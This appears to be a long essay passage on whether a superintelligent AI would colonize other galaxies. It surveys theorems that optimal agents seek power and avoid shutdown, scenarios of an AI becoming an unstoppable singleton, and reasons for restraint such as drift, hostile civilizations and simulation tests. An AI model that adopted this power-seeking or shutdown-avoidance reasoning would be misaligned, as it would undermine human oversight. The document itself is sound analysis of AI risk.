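An agent that wanted just two 1s at Home could get them without touching Away, so the main theorem would not apply. A weaker theorem would still apply. Burning Away's cells would not set the agent back, so at least one of its equally good plans burns some of them, though another leaves them alone.

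In effect, the main theorem applies the test for expansion to a case where more resources would serve the goal and acquiring them carries no risk and returns at least as much as it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful for answering people who expect an AI to ignore a region simply because it has no interest in it. They have to argue that the AI would lose more than it gained by taking the region's resources.

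The common pool is the least realistic part of the model when the regions are galaxies, because most galaxies an AI could reach are too far away to send anything back. If the AI cared only about home, those galaxies would add nothing to its pool, so the theorem would not show that it had a reason to go there. The model also leaves out delay, since only the final state counts, and it assumes that the agent can predict the results of everything it does, including how any rivals will respond. The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, and the agent strips Away completely because every cell there is worth a flip at Home.

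### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to do without assumptions about what the agent wants. They used the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent starting there could do:

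POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A dead end then has a power of ½, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws. With n places to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1).

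The main argument is about symmetry. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and a reward function gives these outcomes 10, 5 and 0 respectively. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Of the six ways to assign the three rewards, two make death best and four make a fruit best, and the player has to stay alive to get either fruit.

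Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one set of options contains a relabeled copy of another, then among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favor the larger set as favor the smaller. They use "most" in this sense when they write that most reward functions favor power. They conclude that agents maximizing their long-run average reward would tend to avoid shutdown, because it is a single state with no way out.

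Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the agent need not be optimal. It only needs to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect its choices. Suppose that for every setting that leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, n different rearrangements of that setting lead it to the larger set. Then settings that lead to the larger set outnumber those that lead to the smaller one by at least n to 1. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game about collecting treasure. One well-known learning algorithm never finds its way out of the first room, so no reward function can make it leave. A better explorer might stay in the room for a key when keys are worth more than swords, but it will leave if the two values are swapped. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so produce more power-seeking.

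The same counting can also make death the more common result. Suppose the character has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend on where it ends up, most reward functions favor climbing down, because survival leads to far more outcomes. If rewards depend only on the first move, each move is best under a fifth of reward functions, so the best move is fatal under four-fifths of them. We therefore can't use the theorems to predict what an AI would do until we know whether its goals concern outcomes or its own actions.

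### Counting planets

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources if they gave the distant future almost as much weight as the present, but none of Turner's theorems is about resources. A simple example shows how a counting argument for expansion might go. Suppose an AI can choose any of ten conditions for its home planet and any of ten for a second planet, and one of the conditions is "untouched". Ten of the 100 combinations leave the second planet untouched. If a reward function gives every combination a different number, the highest number goes to one of those ten in only 10 percent of the ways to rearrange the numbers. With a third planet, the best combination leaves both distant planets untouched in only 1 percent. With billions of galaxies, almost every reward function favors changing something far away.

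This argument for expansion depends on valuing every combination separately. Suppose instead that the AI scores 1 if its home planet ends up in one particular condition, and 0 otherwise. Ten of the 100 combinations then score 1, and the AI can succeed without leaving home. There are about 17 trillion ways to distribute ten 1s among 100 combinations, each a different reward function. In about a third of them, the AI can score 1 only by changing the second planet. In exactly one, it can score 1 only by leaving that planet alone. In the remaining two thirds, it can score 1 either way. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" ignores these ties, so by that definition most of these reward functions favor expansion, by trillions to one.

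Only ten of the 17 trillion goals are local ones that, like the original, depend only on the home planet. The count therefore includes very few goals of the kind that gives an AI the least reason to expand.

The count also doesn't measure how much the agent gains. By the n/(n + 1) rule, an AI that can settle in any of 1,000 end states at home gets an average reward of about 0.999, and one that can choose from a million gets about 0.999999. A one-in-a-thousand risk of ending up with nothing would cancel the difference. A paperclip maximizer would accept far greater risks, because a galaxy would give it more material for paperclips as well as more end states to choose from.

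### From counts to forecasts

Counting reward functions would forecast behavior only if every rearrangement were equally likely. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be much more likely than others, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. In the Pac-Man example, only two of the six assignments favor death, but if a developer chose one of those two 90 percent of the time, death would be the right prediction. Turner and colleagues reply that developers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

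A second gap lies between the reward function and the trained system. Rewards adjust a network during training, but as Turner and Tadepalli note, the resulting network need not pursue reward. Predicting its behavior would require knowing which reward functions developers will use and what goals each of them produces, and the theorems establish neither.

Thorstad denies that the theorems establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his name for the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try.

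Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going in. Defenders could accept this, but then developers would have an easy way to make AIs harmless. Or they could object that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

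The same problem affects any count of galaxies. If we list every arrangement of atoms on the home planet but describe each galaxy only as "settled" or "unsettled", the planet can easily have more states than the galaxies. Describing both in equal detail gives the galaxies more states, but this matters only if the AI's goal depends on those details.

Thorstad's final objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse assignment exists, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

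This is a good objection, because the theorems don't explain how an agent gets its values. Anyone answering it has to argue that training could easily have produced different goals. Turner and Tadepalli suggest this when they compare changing an AI's rewards to altering a person's reward circuitry, though they call the idea speculation. Thorstad's reassurance also depends on training. He thinks that even a superintelligence whose capacity for moral learning was far from perfect would conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

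### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI's desires are random, and still finds no general bias toward acquiring resources. In his model, every possible world is equally likely to satisfy the AI, and knowing how much it likes one world gives no information about how much it likes the others. So in a single choice between two options, such as whether to launch a probe, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one.

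This result is less damaging to instrumental convergence than it sounds, because people expect an AI to gather resources for later choices, and no later choices follow a single choice. For sequences of choices, Gallow does find a bias toward keeping options open. Suppose an AI can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose from 99 other prizes tomorrow. If each of the 100 prizes is equally likely to be its favorite, there is only a 1 percent chance that it should take today's. Gallow also finds biases toward options that leave less to chance and toward the AI keeping its present desires.

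A bias toward more choices can lead an AI to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow's biases toward having more choices and against leaving things to chance also seem to conflict over expansion. Launching probes toward a billion galaxies would open up many later choices but leave a great deal to chance.

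Gallow and Turner reach different results partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow counts the AI's own choices as part of the outcome, as he argues they are in real decisions. The AI could then dislike building probes as easily as it could like what they bring back. He also warns that a choice may be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will pick either.

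The bias toward keeping present desires matters for expansion because distant colonies are useful to an AI only if its probes still serve its goal when they arrive. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue something it still wants. But this objection doesn't affect the usefulness of resources. An AI that wants paperclips now still has a reason to send out probes that will go on making them.

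Whether acquiring resources promotes almost any goal depends on what it means to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Sharadin considers two accounts, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither supports dangerous instrumental convergence. The theorems on power mostly avoid this problem by assuming an agent that ranks its options by expected utility or reward. But that assumption is the first premise of the argument for expansion, and real AIs may not satisfy it.

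### Ranking options by power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and has random goals, with no outcome favored in advance and no possible set of goals ruled out. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes).

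Tarsney proves that if one option lets an agent do everything another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first option, though not certain to. The agent is certain to choose it if it lets the agent get a little more of whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might meet this condition, though he calls the connection tenuous. Bostrom's argument about small goals relies on the same condition, because it requires distant stars to make even 32 paperclips slightly more secure. If launching probes adds more danger than the stars remove, expansion doesn't meet the condition, and the agent is no longer certain to choose it.

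Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and still predict what random agents will do. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. Option B lets the agent pick one outcome to receive a 25 percent chance and gives each of the others about 8 percent. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose A, which guarantees a good result, while B offers about a 92 percent chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose B, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success, compared with about 11 percent under A. We therefore can't say which option offers more power without knowing what the agent wants.

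Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would want such power unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. He thinks convergence might have relatively little predictive value in a world of many powerful agents, where none could hope for such control. He also notes that the exact odds matter less for judging danger, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

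Tarsney's result applies more strongly to control of the Earth than to control of the reachable universe, even though the latter looks like near-absolute power. An AI that humans could switch off has a great deal to gain from becoming a singleton, whatever its goal. Once it is a singleton, it can already bring about almost any outcome nearby, and taking the galaxies adds only distant outcomes. These would be extremely valuable to a paperclip maximizer, but an AI with a local goal would already expect to do very well without them, which is one of Tarsney's exceptions.

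Even if the AI took every galaxy it could reach, its power would not be absolute. It would lose contact with most of its territory, so it would have to decide in advance what each colony should do and rely on its probes to carry out the plan for billions of years.

Power in Tarsney's sense also depends on what an agent could do, even if it never does it. A singleton with a working launcher and no rivals could wait a year and lose almost none of the galaxies within reach. Launching would close off some options, such as leaving those galaxies untouched. The result therefore gives an AI more reason to acquire and protect the ability to expand than to use it. Whether the AI would ever launch depends on what it ultimately wants.

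## Reasons for a capable AI to stay near home

An AI that would gain from another galaxy might still leave it alone if going there put something more valuable at risk. It must decide separately whether to send anything out, whether to use up what it finds, and whether to let anyone notice. It could scatter probes that consume almost nothing, or use all of its own star's output without leaving home. A good reason against one of these may not be a reason against the others.

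### Colonies beyond control

In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Anders Sandberg notes that a light signal can get from any person on Earth to any other in about a seventh of a second. An AI that asked its colony in the Andromeda galaxy a question would wait 5 million years for the answer. By then the colony might have different goals or have become a rival.

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a cautious civilization would never build self-copying probes. *Fermi paradox paper touching on FAI* explains that they feared a mutated probe might destroy its makers' home planet, or multiply until it had turned all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself.

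Sandberg thinks people underestimate how reliable copying can be. Suppose a probe stores 21 copies of its instructions, each a quadrillion bits long, and once a year resets each bit to the majority value. An error lasts only if the same bit flips in at least 11 copies in the same year. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and one such probe sits at each of 4 × 10²⁰ stars for 10 billion years, the chance of any lasting error would be about one in 700 trillion. This assumes that the flips are independent and that the checking machinery never fails.

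Even with error correction, a colony that learns and reasons may come to interpret the same instructions differently. Sandberg worries more about this drift, especially in settlements with their own cultures, and he proposes using very few generations to limit it. One probe goes straight to each galaxy, builds a base from an asteroid, and sends probes to all the stars there, so every star is two generations from home.

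If each new generation had a one-in-10,000 chance of changing its goals, 0.02 percent of the colonies would have different goals after two generations. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 7.7 light-years would take about 13,000 generations, after which 73 percent of the lineages would have changed their goals. Stopping often to rebuild makes a probe more likely to survive dust and aging, but it also gives its goals more chances to change.

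Even an exact copy of an AI can become its rival if the AI wants its own survival or reward, because each copy wants that for itself. This conflict doesn't arise from a goal like making paperclips, since the copies all want the same paperclips. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) makes a similar point about unrelated AIs. If every superintelligence has the preference "I want high reward", building one more does the others little good.

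Drift is therefore a strong reason for an AI with self-centered or local goals to stay home, because colonies would add danger and little else. It is a weak reason for a paperclip maximizer, which would still get half the clips if half its colonies went astray. The most distant colonies would be impossible to control, but they couldn't harm home because nothing sent that far could ever come back.

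### Older civilizations

A new superintelligence can't be sure that it is the first. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) applies game theory to an especially bad possibility, that self-copying probes are already destroying any civilization they find. Science fiction readers know these probes as berserkers, from Fred Saberhagen's novels. In the interview, Sandberg suggests that someone might release them by accident, out of a belief that life is bad, or to keep the universe free of industry.

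Sandberg doubts that berserkers exist, putting the probability at perhaps 1 percent or less. To be effective, they would have to destroy rival probes as well as civilizations. In his models this leads to an arms race that consumes more and more resources, and the war should be easy to see. They would also have to strike within a century or two of a civilization's first radio signals, before it spread through space and became hard to wipe out.

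Even if he is wrong, staying home might not help. Berserkers that attack any technological civilization would attack an AI whether or not it launched probes, so the AI might be safer if it spread out quickly.

Guards that react only to expansion are more of a deterrent. A civilization sleeping until the universe cools would want to protect its resources, and might have left machines to stop anyone who launches self-copying probes. Sandberg says these machines might issue a warning or send an asteroid. In 2018 he gave the sleeping-civilization hypothesis a probability of about 10 percent, but that was before Bennett and colleagues disputed the physics behind it.

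How much such a risk matters depends on the AI's goal. Suppose that launching probes will either win an AI the whole reachable universe or get it destroyed. With the bounded utility function R/(1 + R), where R is the number of stars it holds, the AI would accept a 10 percent risk of destruction if it held fewer than nine stars, and a 1 percent risk if it held fewer than 99. A paperclip maximizer would accept either risk, while an AI fully satisfied with the one star it already held would accept neither.

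Fear of others can also be a reason to expand. Sandberg thinks the best defense against hostile probes is a widely dispersed police force of von Neumann probes that can repair and copy themselves. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that AIs that came to see open-ended expansion as dangerous or immoral would naturally suppress it by force. An AI would have to travel to do that beyond its own star system, even if it took almost no resources for itself.

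### The possibility of a simulation

An AI might also doubt that the stars are real, a possibility Bostrom raised in 2012. If advanced civilizations run enormous numbers of detailed simulations, most minds like the AI's might be simulated. Whoever runs such a simulation could switch it off when the AI launches its first probe.

It is hard to say how seriously an AI should take this. In his 2024 paper, Bostrom imagines that a fair quantum coin toss decides whether a simulating civilization ever arises. If only one outcome happens, the AI might put its chance of being simulated at about 50 percent. If quantum mechanics implies that both happen in different branches of reality, vast numbers of simulations certainly exist, and the AI might conclude that it is almost certainly in one.

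Some AIs would launch even if they were nearly certain they were simulated. Suppose each real AI has 999 simulated counterparts in the same apparent situation, and the simulated ones lose everything if they launch. An AI whose goal is to get as many real stars as possible has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the real one, so launching would gain it 4 × 10¹⁷ stars on average, compared with at most one if it stays home.

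The simulators could change this by giving real resources outside the simulation to simulated AIs that stay home. But each of the 999 would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ stars, which adds up to the whole reachable universe. Running more simulations doesn't help, because it makes each AI more confident that it is simulated but divides the reward among more AIs. Persuading AIs with satiable goals would take far fewer resources, since one star each would be enough.

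*Simulation Gambit* claims that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see cooperation as its "dominant" strategy. In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as any other whatever the facts are. Restraint isn't dominant for a paperclip maximizer, because if the world is real, staying home means giving up nearly all the paperclips it could have made.

The AI would also have to guess what the simulators want. Bostrom mentions simulations that run until a fixed date, and others that run until someone builds a superintelligence. In either case, restraint would not keep the simulation going. The simulators might be waiting to see an AI expand. The argument for restraint is stronger if the AI has a specific reason to think it is being tested for trustworthiness, since the testers would presumably want to see restraint.

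### Norms set by others

In a 2024 draft outline, Bostrom includes simulators in a larger group he calls the cosmic host, the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include galactic civilizations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be in a simulation. The host may have norms, as countries do, and he argues that any superintelligence we build should respect them.

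The prudential reason is that members of the host might treat an AI according to how it behaves, and could thereby influence even an AI they can never reach. Suppose the AI wants paperclips to exist anywhere at all, and a civilization beyond the cosmic horizon can predict what AIs like it will do. That civilization might make paperclips in its own region if it predicts that the AI will respect its wishes in ours. The AI, reasoning about such civilizations, might then hold back even though no message passes between them.

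A short story by Yvain (2011) has a similar setup, with two civilizations a thousand light-years apart whose information about each other is a thousand years old. The narrator, a superintelligence that awakens in one of them, can't tell whether it is the first and spends its first few milliseconds negotiating the terms of its surrender.

Unlike most reasons for restraint, this one could influence a paperclip maximizer more than an AI with modest aims, because distant civilizations can offer the maximizer more of what it wants. They have nothing to offer an AI that cares only about its home planet, or only about paperclips within its reach, unless they might one day meet it.

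Bostrom also gives moral reasons. Norms of this kind might be part of what morality is, or the host might know more about morality than we do. Or we might owe others some deference, as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment has reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open. He notes that we can expect a superintelligence to act on the prudential reasons, but that to act on the moral ones it may need moral motives of its own, which a paperclip maximizer lacks.

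The argument requires five conditions to hold. Other advanced beings must exist, be able to coordinate over vast distances or without any contact, and care about what happens in places they don't control. Their wishes must agree well enough to form a norm that an outsider has reason to follow, and the AI must be able to work out what the norm is. If each condition had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be about 3 percent. Evolution on other planets may also have produced minds too unlike ours to bargain or predict one another in the way the argument requires.

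Even if cosmic norms exist, they might not favor staying home. Bostrom allows that they might let each member use a portion of the resources it controls for its own purposes. His list of conceivable ways to divide influence includes "one joule of free energy one vote", a rule that would give an AI a reason to collect as much energy as possible.

He is more confident that the host would care how cooperative a new AI is. An AI's cooperativeness may depend partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. He writes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. He suggests that it could be easier to build a superintelligence with a highly satiable goal than one fully aligned with human wishes. Such an AI would have little reason to take distant galaxies even if there were no host.

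### Turning inward

Some writers think an advanced intelligence would lose interest in expansion even without outside pressure. Ćirković's *Against the Empire* (2008) contrasts two models of a civilization whose members are no longer biological. The "empire-state" spreads without limit, while the "city-state" stays compact and focuses on using its resources better, because signal delays and noise make a civilization less efficient beyond a certain size.

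His main argument is that machines that don't compete to pass on genes would have no urge to expand. Humans spread over the Earth partly because natural selection favored organisms that had many offspring and filled new territory. He considers it illogical to expect such machines to pursue "the same old, biological, Darwinian aims and goals".

This is a fair criticism of forecasts that assume life naturally colonizes. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on inherited urges, which a paperclip maximizer lacks. Ćirković suggests that improving knowledge and intelligence might replace biological drives, but more matter and energy could be very useful for that goal too.

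Ćirković also argues that efficiency makes expansion unnecessary. Stars turn less than 1 percent of their mass into usable energy through fusion, while the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much. A civilization that tapped this energy could stay in one place for an extremely long time. The argument is strong for an AI with limited needs, but an AI with a resource-linear goal would still have reason to expand, because getting ten times as much energy from each star makes the next star ten times as valuable.

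Ćirković's claim that interstellar travel will always require great resources has not held up as well. Armstrong and Sandberg later estimated that the launches would take very little energy compared with what a galaxy offers. Ćirković is more convincing when he argues that expansion takes far more resources if someone already occupies the destination and fights back. He also objects to expansion on ethical grounds and thinks the forces needed to build an empire could be turned against its own citizens. These last two concerns would restrain only an AI that shared them.

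He argues against occupying and consuming distant places, but he still expects his city-state to monitor the galaxy with tiny probes and perhaps bring back resources from nearby systems.

In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart (2012) proposes that a universal process, comparable to the development of an embryo, leads every sufficiently advanced civilization to ever denser and more efficient forms of computing, and finally to something like a black hole. He suggests that black holes may be ideal for computing, collecting energy, and traveling forward in time to merge with other civilizations. He writes on Centauri Dreams that each civilization would then compare its incomplete knowledge with that of the others.

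Smart also argues that advanced civilizations might consider it wrong to send probes or one-way messages, because a civilization that received one would develop less independently and have less new to contribute at the merger.

An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible might find this attractive. A paperclip maximizer would not, because a black hole would destroy its paperclips. Dense computing is also only a way of arranging matter, and an AI that used it might still want more matter. The comparison with embryos is the weakest part of the argument. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on a long line of ancestors, and nobody has shown that civilizations have gone through a similar process. Smart does offer a test. If he is right, the radio signals that young civilizations leak into space should reliably stop as those civilizations mature.

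### Spreading without taking much

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that a civilization could turn inward, doing most of its computing at home, and still send out probes as insurance, in the form of small archives and observatories. He is responding partly to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who proposed earlier in 2026 that rational AI advisers would dismiss galactic expansion as a matter of prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the goal, and that backups serve any civilization that wants its knowledge to survive.

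His example is a 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometer of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would supply every star system within about 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. To answer Sagan and Newman's worry, he proposes limited copying, regular audits and the ability to shut probes down remotely. But a shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away, so the limits would have to be built in from the start.

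Ivliev considers such a program rational if

pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would wipe out a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on its survival and its knowledge, and c is the cost of the program. Since c is tiny, he concludes that almost any civilization that cares about its long-term future should send some probes.

The formula leaves out the possibility that backups fail or do harm. If they work with probability e, and the program has a chance d of causing the loss it was meant to prevent, the condition becomes

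(pe − d)V > c.

When V is enormous and c is tiny, the decision depends almost entirely on whether pe is greater than d. If the chance of disaster (p) is one in a thousand and backups work half the time (e), the program is worthwhile only if its own chance of causing a disaster (d) is below about one in 2,000. The risk of a hostile colony or an angry neighbor could easily matter more than the launch cost. The formula also justifies only as many backups as the AI needs for security, which may be very few.

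In quiet expansion, Ivliev's probes might reach every part of the galaxy while leaving nearly all of its matter alone. An AI that wanted knowledge, early warning or insurance could get most of what it wanted this way. For a paperclip maximizer, sending probes would be only the first step, because it would also want to turn that matter into paperclips.

Hiding is much harder to combine with heavy energy use. Ćirković expects an efficient civilization to be almost invisible, because stray light is wasted energy, as it is with a badly designed street lamp. But an AI that used the Sun's whole output would eventually have to radiate the same amount of power as heat, however cleverly it computed, so it could stay dark only by using less.

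Slower travel also shrinks the reachable region, to about 20,000 galaxies at 1 percent of light speed. An AI that wanted only a safe copy of itself would lose nothing by going slowly. One with a resource-linear goal would travel that slowly only if going faster made it far more likely to be destroyed.

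## Many agents, and the evidence of an empty sky

The risks of drifting colonies, hostile neighbors and watchful simulators would keep some AIs at home but not others. If one AI controls every launcher, its reasons alone determine whether probes are sent. If many AIs can launch probes, the stars stay untouched only while all of them hold back, so the AI that most wants to expand may matter more than the typical one. Olson (2015) remarks in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* that once a civilization fills a galaxy of 10¹¹ solar systems, even the mildest preference for further expansion in any one system would be enough for expansion to continue.

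### One exception among 500

Suppose 500 AIs can each launch a probe, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of having an insatiable goal, one that keeps gaining from more resources at any scale. The chance that at least one of them has such a goal is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or 99.3 percent. If each AI's chance were only 0.1 percent, the total would still be 39 percent.

These figures assume that the AIs are independent, and they probably wouldn't be. Developers train AIs on similar data with similar methods, and many running AIs are copies of one model. If the 500 were copies of five independently trained models, the chance that at least one had insatiable goals would fall to 4.9 percent. The training method could also link the risks. If there were a 90 percent chance that the usual method never produces insatiable goals, and a 10 percent chance that it produces them in one AI out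 of ten, each AI's chance would still be 1 percent, but the chance of at least one would be only about 10 percent. But if any of the AIs did have insatiable goals, around 50 of them would.

An insatiable AI would also have to build a launcher before anyone stopped it. A singleton or an agreement could prevent that. But as Olson (2020) points out in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, restraint requires everyone to agree, because a single decision to launch one fast, self-copying spacecraft is enough to start expansion. The agreement would also have to last. If it had a 1 percent chance of collapsing every thousand years, its chance of surviving a million years would be about 1 in 23,000. An AI that broke it after a million years could still reach almost all the galaxies that were reachable at the start.

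### Five motives for expansion

After working out how a civilization could settle the universe, Armstrong and Sandberg gave five reasons to expect that someone would do it. Some groups would want to settle it, such as utilitarians who want to spread value, space enthusiasts and certain religious groups. Others would want to escape from a dominant group. The expansion of space would help them, because fugitives who headed for the edge of the reachable universe fast enough could be beyond pursuit before anyone knew which way they had gone. The dominant group might then send "police probes" everywhere to prevent settlement or escape. A civilization might also spread out to survive disasters such as supernovas and civil wars. Finally, it might take over the universe to stop others from doing so.

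The last of these motives could move an AI that had no use for a second star. Let p be the chance that a rival will expand if the AI doesn't, L what the AI would lose as a result, and c the cost and danger of launching first. The AI should launch if

pL > c.

If the AI would lose everything should a rival expand, and launching first adds a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss, the AI should launch as soon as it thinks the chance of a rival expanding is greater than one in a million. The rival can do the same calculation, which makes it more likely to expand, so two AIs that would both prefer an empty universe could end up filling it with guards.

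Armstrong and Sandberg go further and claim that grabbing the universe first always minimizes the risk. That is too strong, because launching might provoke an older civilization that would otherwise have left the AI alone. But an AI doesn't need an insatiable goal to have this motive, so many more kinds of AI might expand.

### Selection for speed

Competition could also change who does the expanding. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagines colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" to other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. The colonists' values vary, and each colony acts on its own. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are descended from those who kept up the highest average speed, whatever their ancestors wanted.

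Suppose, for example, that one seed in a thousand survives the trip, and that a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. After 100 years it can launch 1,024 seeds and expect about one to survive. If it waited another ten years it could expect two survivors, but they would arrive ten years later, when faster colonists had already taken the oases. Hanson's general result is that at the leading edge only one seed from each oasis survives on average, so nearly all of a colony's growth goes into reaching the next oasis.

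This kind of selection requires colonies that differ from one another and many generations for the differences to matter. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme has at most two colonization steps, so a preference for speed has little opportunity to evolve. *Space races* adds that such a scheme isn't optimized for speed, so internal competition might lead to other strategies. Hanson (2008) himself says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. AIs that copied their goals accurately would also leave less variation for selection to act on.

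Rivals would have a reason to hurry even without evolution. A probe traveling at 81 percent of light speed overtakes one that left a million years earlier at 80 percent after about 65 million light-years, ignoring the expansion of space. Almost all reachable galaxies are farther away than that, so a slight advantage in speed matters more than a million-year head start. But the fastest AI wins the race whatever its goals, and one that only wants to stand guard could travel as fast as a paperclip maximizer.

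### Why nobody has arrived

If expansion takes few resources and many AIs would want it, AIs built by other civilizations should have reached us by now. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart estimated that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts. That is far less than the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years.

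Other galaxies make the puzzle harder. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. For launches 5 billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, the number is 388 million.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, asks how common expanders would have to be to fill the universe. His model uses only the rate at which they arise, their speed, and how early they can first appear. If they travel at a tenth of light speed and can first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one expander per million galaxies would be enough to fill half of the universe by today. Near light speed, one per billion would be enough. In either case, ten times as many expanders would fill 99.9 percent.

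We can't infer directly from our existence that expanders are rarer than this. If they prevent new civilizations from arising in their territory, everyone who wonders how common they are lives somewhere they haven't reached. Any estimate has to allow for this selection effect.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how common expanding civilizations are. It calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the territory it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. No civilization like ours can arise inside that territory. The model has three parameters.

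The first describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. Suppose evolution has to get through n "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t then grows as

tⁿ.

On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, so short gaps suggest many steps. Life appeared about 400 million years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12 or 13 steps. Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which implies about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate.

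If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so most civilizations should arise long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises in an empty region has to do so before then.

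The second parameter is how often expanders arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, even though we may never become one.

The third is expansion speed. Slow expanders would occupy large, visible patches of our sky, and we see none. Fast expanders arrive soon after their light does, so they have already overrun most of the places from which they would be visible. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

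With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. If our descendants expanded, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. An AI from Earth could expect to get well under 1 percent of the reachable galaxies, because others would take the rest.

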